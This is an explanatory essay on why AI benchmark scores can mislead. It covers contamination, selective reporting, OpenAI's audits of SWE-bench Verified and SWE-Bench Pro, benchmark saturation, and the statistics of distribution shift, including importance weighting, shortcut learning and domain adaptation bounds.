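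Those models are now outdated, and a small drop on GSM1k in 2024 is not evidence about a different benchmark in 2026. Other researchers alter existing maths problems instead of writing new ones, which also tests whether a model has learned a method or memorised an answer.

A more direct check is to ask a model to recite the benchmark. If it can complete a question from its first few words, or quote a solution that it can't look up, it has almost certainly seen that item before. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model may have learned something useful from an item without being able to repeat it. Reciting an item also doesn't show how many points contamination has added to the score. To estimate that, testers need to compare the score with the model's score on items it can't have seen.

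### Training for the test's format

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test by training it on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, since practice at answering questions may be what a model needs. But comparisons between models are misleading if some have had much more of this training than others.

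Suppose an older model has the knowledge to answer 70% of a test's questions but loses a fifth of those marks because it handles the format badly, so it scores 56%. A newer model has the knowledge to answer only 65%, but it has been trained thoroughly on the format and scores 65%. A search of the newer model's training data would find no test items.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues address this by giving every model the same practice before testing it. In the example, the older model would then lead by 70% to 65%. When they did this with real models on GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU, the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with a similar amount of computing largely disappeared. Much of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from better preparation for these kinds of questions.

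The method works only for models that outsiders can train further, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones. It also doesn't show whether the practice was worthwhile, which depends on how the model is used. Practice at multiple-choice questions does little for someone who never asks them, but practice at fixing small Python bugs helps a company that has many of them. Training on scenarios like those in a safety test raises the same question, and the consequences are worse if the good behaviour doesn't carry over to real use.

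### Publishing only the best result

Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the model. A developer tests several versions, or one version under several conditions, and publishes only the highest score. For example, GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Verified differed by about six points between two harnesses. Both scores are genuine measurements, but a reader who sees only one can't know there was another.

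*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors above the average. This is regressional Goodhart again, but readers can't correct for it because they don't know how many versions the developer tested.

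Singh and colleagues also found that a few large companies received a large share of the site's data, which they could use to train models for its visitors' tastes. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The remedy for selective reporting takes less effort than the others. A leaderboard can require developers to register every version before testing it and then publish all the scores, or it can retest the chosen version with new votes.

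### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, 18 months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

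They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention, such as the function name in the Pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. For example, one SymPy task came from a change that fixed three issues. The model received the description of only one, but the tests covered all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

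The 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks chosen because a model kept failing them, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. This selection also made the audit likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lax, because a model would seldom keep failing a task whose tests accept almost anything.

If all 82 tasks had been impossible to pass honestly, the highest possible honest score would have been 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps some of the faulty tests were easier to satisfy than the reviewers thought, since a model can sometimes guess a function's name from a project's conventions. The other obvious explanation is that the model had seen the solutions.

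OpenAI found evidence of this kind of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called edit_only that was not clearly specified in the issue. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added to Django around version 4.1, which matches the release notes.

OpenAI checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a change to the astronomy library Astropy. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its fix from the task's identification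 number alone.

GPT-5 had the solutions when it generated the questions, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. The evidence that all three companies' models had been exposed to some of the tasks is convincing. But OpenAI published no estimate of how many points this added to each model's score, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores.

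### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, built by Scale AI. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

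The two figures are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion. Even so, the engineers were stricter than the agents, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any task they reviewed. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so there may be more faults.

This audit also found tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. Faulty tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose that a benchmark's tests reject every solution on 20% of tasks and accept every solution on 5%. A model that could solve a share q of fair tasks would then score

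0.75q + 0.05.

A model that could solve 90% of fair tasks would score 72.5%, while one that could solve 10% would score 12.5%. The faults raise the scores of models that could solve less than 20% of fair tasks and lower the scores of those that could solve more.

In both benchmarks, the issues and tests were written by programmers to collaborate with each other, often after long discussion, so a test written to check one particular fix may reject other correct ones. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks for testing models. It also points out that better models make it easier to find faults in tests, which may help to explain why these audits found many faults that earlier reviewers had missed.

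### Private tests and saturation

Keeping test items private guards against contamination, and OpenAI says it will invest in more private benchmarks. But privacy makes other faults harder to find. Outsiders could check the SWE-bench tasks because they were public, whereas most of FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and many of their errors went unnoticed until the 2026 review. Developers can also still report results on a private test selectively and train models for its format.

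Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, questioned whether keeping a benchmark private keeps it useful for longer. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and private ones were no less saturated than public ones.

This is weak evidence against private tests, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Saturation is also a different problem from contamination, since models can reach the top of a private test by becoming good at the task, which secrecy can't and shouldn't prevent. The argument for private items is that they make a high score more believable, and Akhtar and colleagues' comparison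 doesn't test that.

The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on how they measured it. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the top and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculated SE as if a test with n items had only √n items. Suppose the top model scores 90% on 500 items and the fifth scores 85%. Calculating SE with 22 items (about √500) gives S = 0.77, which counts as high saturation, while using all 500 gives S = 0.003, which counts as very low.

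Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category when they used the full number of items, although the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same. Claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another are therefore safer than claims about how many are saturated. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

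Their advice is sensible whatever the exact figures. Benchmark makers should use enough items to separate the models they want to compare, publish the uncertainty, replace items regularly and decide in advance when to retire a test. New items protect against contamination and repeated use but make results harder to compare over time. If a new model scores 75% on this year's items and an old one scored 80% on last year's, the new items may be harder. Running the old model on the new items would settle the question, if the developer still offers that model.

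Some groups now audit benchmarks regularly. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to provide consistent information about the quality of benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include the results of audits and leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists.

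The second score could make a big difference on SWE-bench Verified. Two models could both score 80% by passing 400 of the 500 tasks. If one fails all 82 faulty tasks, it passes 400 of the other 418, or 96%. If the other passes 60 of the faulty tasks, it passes only 340 of the rest, or 81%. The first model is probably better at programming, and the second probably passed the faulty tasks by guessing well or having seen the answers.

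## What it means for data to lie outside the training distribution

A benchmark with sound tasks and no contamination can still mislead a buyer whose cases differ from those on the test. Data is in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. The distributions that matter here are those of the training data, the test set, and the cases people bring to the system.

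A held-out test set usually has the same distribution as the training data because both are drawn from the same pool. Suppose a researcher collects scans from two hospitals, shuffles them and sets aside a fifth for testing. Both parts contain scans from the same two hospitals in about the same proportions. A high test score is good evidence that the model will do well on new patients at those hospitals, but it isn't good evidence that the model will do well at a third hospital.

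*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) points out that textbook methods ignore this problem. In the first chapter, Amos Storkey gives the example of a camera company that develops recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for other makes. Testing on more photographs from its own cameras would make the score more precise without showing whether the software works on other makes.

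Developers of language models don't make their benchmarks by shuffling the training data, so the distributions of training data, test data and real-world use can all differ. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions with its Claude models from one week in April 2025 and found that Python accounted for 14% of queries, JavaScript and TypeScript for 31%, and HTML and CSS for 28%. The analysis left out team and enterprise plans, and usage has probably changed since, but a test without any JavaScript clearly doesn't match this kind of use. A JavaScript task is outside the test distribution but probably within the training distribution, since the web is full of JavaScript, though developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on.

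### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Let P be the distribution of the training or test data and Q the distribution of the data the model receives in use. P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x among cases whose answer is y.

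In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer doesn't:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public may change how much people smoke, but somebody who still smokes 20 cigarettes a day has the same risk as before.

In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, but cases with a given answer look the same as before:

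Q(y) ≠ P(y), Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, to diagnose it from chest X-rays. In January the model diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak has made the disease more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray.

To extend their example, suppose the model detects 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. In August it flags about 0.1% of patients and is right about 99.9% of all patients. If q is the true share with pneumonia in January, then

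0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05,

so q is about 8.3%, well above the 5% that the model reports. The model is as good as before on patients with pneumonia and on patients without it, but its overall accuracy has fallen to 96.7%. Of the patients it clears, 3.5% have pneumonia, compared with 0.04% in August. The method that Lipton and colleagues propose solves equations of this kind for any number of diagnoses, without needing the right answers for the January patients. It does require that every diagnosis met in January also occurs in the August data.

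In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes:

Q(x) = P(x), Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

*Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the news articles stay the same. A program that recommends articles will then make mistakes on the kinds of article it used to get right. Its operators can discover this only by finding out what the reader now wants, not by looking at the articles. Usage of the term "concept drift" varies, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change over time in inputs, answers or the relationship between them.

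Deciding which kind of shift has occurred can require an assumption. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in the setting it studies, data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift. It helps to know what causes what. Smoking causes lung cancer, so a change in how many people smoke shouldn't affect the risk of a given smoker. Pneumonia causes coughing, so during an outbreak a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia. A hospital that mistook the outbreak for covariate shift would assume that a cough meant the same as it did before the outbreak, and would underestimate the number of patients with pneumonia.

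### Reweighting a test score

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats a distribution as a mixture of domains such as hospitals or regions. It distinguishes subpopulation shift, where only the proportions of known domains change, from domain generalisation, where a system meets domains that were absent from its training data.

If only the mix changes, a tester can often correct the score. Suppose 90% of a test's items are of type A, on which a system is right 95% of the time, and 10% are of type B, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its score is

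0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%.

A company that meets both types equally often should expect

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%.

The company can work this out from the test results and its own records, without running the system again. In effect, it gives each A item a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each B item a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, then averages the weighted scores.

The same calculation works for individual inputs. Let r(x) be the system's expected error on input x. If the relationship between inputs and answers is the same on the test as in use, so is r(x), and the expected error in use is

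Σ Q(x) r(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · r(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution in which each input has the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). A tester can therefore estimate the error in use from n test items as

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the error on a single item. This is called importance weighting. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, prove that a version of it gives an almost unbiased estimate for any model and any measure of error, provided that the weights are finite and known.

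The weights are finite only if P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is, which means that every case met in use must be able to occur in the test data. Suppose the company's work is 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% a type C that the test doesn't contain. Types A and B contribute 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 62 percentage points. Type C could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the test shows only that accuracy in use lies between 62% and 82%. Testing more A and B items would not narrow this range. Assuming that C is as hard as B would give 74%, but nothing in the test supports that assumption.

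Even when the condition holds, rare cases make the result imprecise. With 450 A items and 50 B items, the original score of 91.5% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The reweighted score of 77.5% has a margin of about 6.9 points, because half of it depends on just 50 items. Sugiyama and colleagues call prediction in regions with few training examples "weak" extrapolation, to distinguish it from prediction in regions with none.

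In practice, tasks aren't labelled A or B, so the weights have to be estimated from data. One way is to train a second model to distinguish test inputs from inputs met in use. If its training data contain equal numbers of both and it gives an input a probability π of coming from use, that input's estimated weight is π/(1 − π).

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop in a system's performance in a new setting into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already known, a changed relationship between inputs and answers, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent before. The method compares the two settings on a mix of cases that are common in both.

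Suppose the company measures its accuracy in use and finds 95% on type A, 50% on type B and 30% on type C, or 64% overall, which is 27.5 points below the test score. One way to form the shared mix is to take the smaller of each type's share in the test and its share in use. This gives 40% A and 10% B, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. With the test accuracies, this mix would score 88%, so 3.5 points of the drop come from having more B cases. With the accuracies measured in use, it would score 86%, so another 2 points come from the lower accuracy on B. The other 22 points come from moving to the company's actual mix, which has even more B and also includes the new type C.

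These parts call for different remedies. If known hard cases become more common, a developer can give them more weight in training. A changed relationship may require new answers for familiar inputs, or extra information about each case. Unfamiliar cases require new examples. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. They acknowledge that the boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary. In the earlier example, some of the effect of the extra B cases falls into each.

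### Generalising, detecting and resisting attack

Ordinary generalisation means getting right answers on new cases from the training distribution, while out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means getting right answers on cases from a different distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalise to cases that bear no resemblance to its training data. A claim that a system "generalises out of distribution" is therefore of little use unless it specifies how the new distribution differs from the training one.

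OOD detection is the separate task of deciding whether an input is unfamiliar, often so that the system can decline to answer. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a detector gives each input x a score s(x) and rejects the input if the score reaches a threshold λ. If a model has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, recognising a cat in a drawing would be OOD generalisation, while declining to label a photograph of a rabbit would be OOD detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that for most tasks, detectors should flag inputs like the rabbit photograph, whose right answer is not among those the model has learned.

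A good detector doesn't make a system reliable, because systems also make mistakes on familiar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) discusses this distinction. In the example with types A, B and C, a perfect detector would reject the 20 cases in every 100 that are type C. The system would answer the other 80 and, at the accuracies the company measured in use, get 22 of them wrong. It would have answered 6 of the 20 rejected cases correctly, because it gets 30% of type C cases right.

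*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) criticises detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, which may not help it recognise a rabbit. It may classify a blurred cat with low confidence but label a rabbit as a cat with high confidence.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that somebody has chosen to make a system fail. Suppose a model answers every question correctly when it is spelled correctly, but each question can be misspelled in 100 ways, five of which make the model give a wrong answer. Random misspellings would lower its accuracy to about 95%, but an attacker who could try all 100 on each question would lower it to zero. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do, even when it is measured on an unusual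 distribution.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put random typos in 5% of the words in questions from the knowledge test MMLU. The accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. The paper describes these typos as OOD, but any model trained on web text has been trained on plenty of them. The result still shows that a score on clean questions overstates accuracy on messy ones. To make sure typos were outside the training distribution, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos.

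### Hard cases for the definition

Literally, out-of-distribution (OOD) data is any data from a different distribution, even if the only change is from 90% type A to 89%. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve the term for new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. "New class" is also hard to define for models that can describe almost any image. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts objects as OOD if they don't fit the scene or have an unusual form. This may identify difficult images, but it is far from the original meaning of the term.

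A new hospital can involve any of the three kinds of shift. One of the datasets Koh and colleagues use has tissue images from five hospitals, and they test models on hospitals absent from training. Earlier work suggests that hospitals in such data differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which is covariate shift. Reweighting could work if the new hospital's stains fall within the range of the others, because most of its images may then resemble known ones, but if its stain is unlike any of theirs, the training data has no similar images to give more weight. The hospital may also have more cancer patients, which is label shift, or doctors who apply a stricter standard of diagnosis, which is concept shift.

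Next year's data may differ from this year's in several ways at once. Koh and colleagues also trained a model to identify land use on satellite images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. The training data included both regions, though with far fewer images from Africa, and had no images from the test years. In programming, old answers can also become wrong over time. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. A fix that worked then may fail with a newer version of a library. This is concept shift if the model is given only the issue. If it is also given the library's version, the change is covariate shift, because the old and new cases are different inputs.

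A task may be outside the test's distribution but inside the training data's, like the JavaScript tasks that SWE-bench Verified lacks. Suppose a model solves 97% of Python tasks both on the test and in use, and Python makes up 14% of its work, as in Anthropic's data. The test alone then shows only that the model's overall success rate is between 13.6% and 99.6%. Few programmers would take the lower figure seriously, because experience and other tests suggest that skill at fixing Python bugs tends to carry over to other languages.

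New combinations of known parts are harder to classify. In another *WILDS* dataset, models predict how molecules will behave in laboratory tests. The training molecules have more than 40,000 different scaffolds, or basic structures. The test molecules have other scaffolds but are made of familiar kinds of atoms. In programming, a model might solve 90% of short Python tasks, 80% of short JavaScript tasks and 70% of long Python tasks on a test that includes no long JavaScript tasks. If JavaScript always lowers the score by 10 points and length always lowers it by 20, the model should solve 60% of long JavaScript tasks. But the two difficulties could make each other worse, and this test can't show whether they do.

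Almost every real task is a new combination of features if it is described in enough detail. Ten programming languages, ten kinds of task and ten sizes of project make 1,000 combinations, twice as many as there are items in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who reweights a score therefore has to choose which differences between tasks to ignore, and the quality of the result depends on that choice.

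## Why evaluation outside the training distribution is harder

A tester can reweight a score only if the test contains the kinds of case that a buyer will meet. Otherwise the tester has to predict how a system will do on cases nobody has tried. The argument that this is harder than ordinary testing has five premises:

1. Different rules can give identical answers on all the test data.
2. No guarantee about new data holds without assumptions about that data.
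3. There is no single out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution to sample from.
4. The cases that matter may be unknown or unlabelled when somebody builds the test.
5. A published OOD test can become training data.

### Rules that agree on the test data

Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, as in an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. A system could tell the animals apart by their shape or by the background. Both rules score 100% on held-out photographs from the same collection, but on photographs of cows on a beach, the shape rule scores 100% and the background rule scores 0%. Testing on another million photographs from the original collection wouldn't show which rule the system uses, because both rules give the same answer on every one.

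*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule that, like the background rule, works on test data from the training distribution but fails elsewhere. Real image classifiers missed cows on beaches and could label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

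A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher on data like its training data than one that follows the intended rule. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model could classify images by shape or by colour. A rule that used only shape was about 85% accurate on both old and new data. Ordinary training on images where colour matched the right answer 98% of the time produced a model that was about 99% accurate on those images, but only 14% accurate on new images with the colours reversed. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the original kind of data would have picked the model that relied on colour.

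In the cow example, by contrast, both rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it produces may depend on arbitrary choices.

A simple example is an epidemic in which β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost nobody is immune, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and only about 4.5% in the second.

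D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was of little or no use for predicting its score on the pixelated images.

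In a comparison of 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, all did about equally well on British people, but how well a predictor did on that group was only weakly correlated with how well it did on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

### Whether better tests can separate the rules

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can design a test for it. Pasting the same cow onto different backgrounds, or using a single labelled photograph of a cow on a beach, would show whether a model relies on the animal or the background. D'Amour and colleagues designed a similar test for language models, measuring whether a model treated a sentence about a doctor as closer in meaning to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and repeating this for other jobs. The models scored almost the same on the standard test, from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their judgements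 and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A large test set may already contain cases that distinguish the shape rule from the background rule. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show a cow away from grass, the shape rule scores 100% and the background rule 99%. That difference is far too large to be chance, but someone who saw only the 99% would probably not guess that the system fails on every photograph of a cow away from grass. To find this out, testers have to record the background of each photograph and report a separate score for each type of background.

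Using a dataset from a different source is easier, but it may not expose a model's shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They ranked the models once by accuracy on five other datasets that earlier researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests, and again by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut could solve with its accuracy on those it couldn't.

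The ranking by one OOD test, NewsQA, had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking by reliance on shortcuts. The correlation was 0.70 for held-out questions from SQuAD itself, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the other OOD tests, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. An ordinary held-out test was therefore a much better guide to reliance on shortcuts than either of those two. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA lost about 16% of its accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts didn't work, compared with about 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions might still expose undocumented shortcuts.

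*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also criticises popular out-of-distribution benchmarks, for leaving out the changes that would make shortcuts harmful. The paper argues that this is why ordinary training often gets the best results on them. For example, if a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, testing it on photographs from another country won't expose the shortcut if those cows also stand on grass.

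### What a guarantee would have to assume

If testers can't try a system on the new data, they might hope to calculate a limit on its error from its old score. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a limit for questions with two possible answers. As before, P is the distribution of the training and test data and Q is the distribution met in use. Let R(f, P) be the error rate of rule f on P. Then, for every rule f that the system could have learned,

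R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error on the old distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates. The second is based on a distance between the two distributions,

d(P, Q) = 2 max |P(g ≠ h) − Q(g ≠ h)|,

where g and h are any two rules the system could have learned, and P(g ≠ h) is how often they give different answers on P. The distance is large if two rules can agree on the old data but disagree on the new. Testers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, although using a finite sample adds a further margin of error. The last term,

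λ = min [R(g, P) + R(g, Q)],

is the combined error of the single rule that does best on the two distributions together.

Suppose the system can learn only the shape rule or the background rule, and 10% of the new photographs show a cow on a beach. The two rules always agree on the old photographs and disagree on 10% of the new ones, so ½ d(P, Q) is 0.1. The shape rule makes no mistakes on either set, so λ is 0. A system with a perfect score on the old photographs will therefore be wrong on at most 10% of the new ones, which is the background rule's error rate. If all the new photographs showed cows on beaches, the limit would be 100%, which rules out no error rate. The same limit would apply to a system that had learned the shape rule, because the formula has to hold for either rule.

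Suppose a new client wants to count only dairy cows, 20% of the new photographs show beef cattle on grass, and the cows on the beach are all dairy cows. The distance is still 0.1, because it doesn't depend on the right answers. But the shape rule is now wrong on 20% of the new photographs and the background rule on 30%, so λ is 0.2 and the limit rises to 30%. A tester who had assumed λ was 0 would have promised an error of at most 10%.

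The photographs alone don't show what the client wants, so the tester needs some labels from the new data to estimate λ. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a system trained on other data. A tester could also use the same labels to measure the error directly.

They tested the theory on Amazon reviews by training models on reviews of one kind of product to recognise praise for clothing. They judged λ negligible, since a word like "excellent" is praise for almost anything. But for books and DVDs, their estimate of the distance alone was well above one half, so the formula could not guarantee better results than guessing. More distant products did lead to more errors, so the distance is still useful as a warning.

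A cleverer method can't remove the need for these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu et al., 2010) proves this with inputs arranged along a line. In one version, the training data contain only odd-numbered points, all with the answer "no", and the new data contain only even-numbered points. The right answer for the even points could be "yes" every time or "no" every time. A system with no labels for the even points has the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more.

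This example is a case of covariate shift, because no point has different answers in the two datasets. If the points are close enough together, the distance between the distributions is also tiny for rules that split the line at a single point. Covariate shift and a small distance are therefore not enough, and the paper proves that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. A small distance and a small λ together are enough. Importance weighting doesn't help with the odd-and-even example, because the training data contain no even points to give more weight.

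### Using what stays the same

Few real shifts are as arbitrary as a switch from odd to even points. A cow has the same shape on a beach as in a pasture, and a disease may have the same causes in two countries. If developers know which relationships stay the same, they can build a model on them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. A model that uses only the causes of the disease should still work. Adding symptoms could make it more accurate, but only if they look the same in both populations.

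A few labelled cases from the new population can help to decide which symptoms to use. Kostin and colleagues studied this for linear models with plenty of training data. If there are K candidate models, and the best one's error on the new data is lower than any other's by at least Δ, the number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to

log K / Δ.

Halving the difference doubles the number of cases needed, and no method can reliably pick the best model with many fewer. Large differences take few cases to detect, and one photograph is enough in the example of the cow on the beach.

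Evidence is mixed on whether causal knowledge helps models generalise in practice. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only the causes of an outcome with models that used all the available information. The latter were more accurate on both old and new data in every task. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that the relationship between some of those causes and the outcome had changed, while other information had stayed reliable. If so, the study doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that calling something a cause doesn't guarantee that its relationship with the outcome will stay the same.

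Training a model to make old and new inputs look alike can also backfire. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that this often matches features such as the background instead of those that determine the answer. Its own method, which allows for changes in such features, improved accuracy by 38.9% over ordinary training on Waterbirds, a test in which a bird's background is misleading. Reported improvements like this need careful checking. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 14 methods on seven image datasets, which found that most reported improvements had come from inconsistent testing.

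### Many ways to be out of distribution

A held-out test set is a sample from one distribution, but "out of distribution" covers all others. An average score across them would depend on how much weight the tester gave each.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift that can give opposite results. In diversity shift, the inputs are of a kind absent from training, such as drawings of cows on grass. In correlation shift, a shortcut stops working or reverses, as with photographs of cows on beaches. A model that identifies cows by the grass behind them would get the drawings right and the beach photographs wrong, while a model that learned the shape of cows from photographs might do the opposite. Neither test alone would show which model generalises better.

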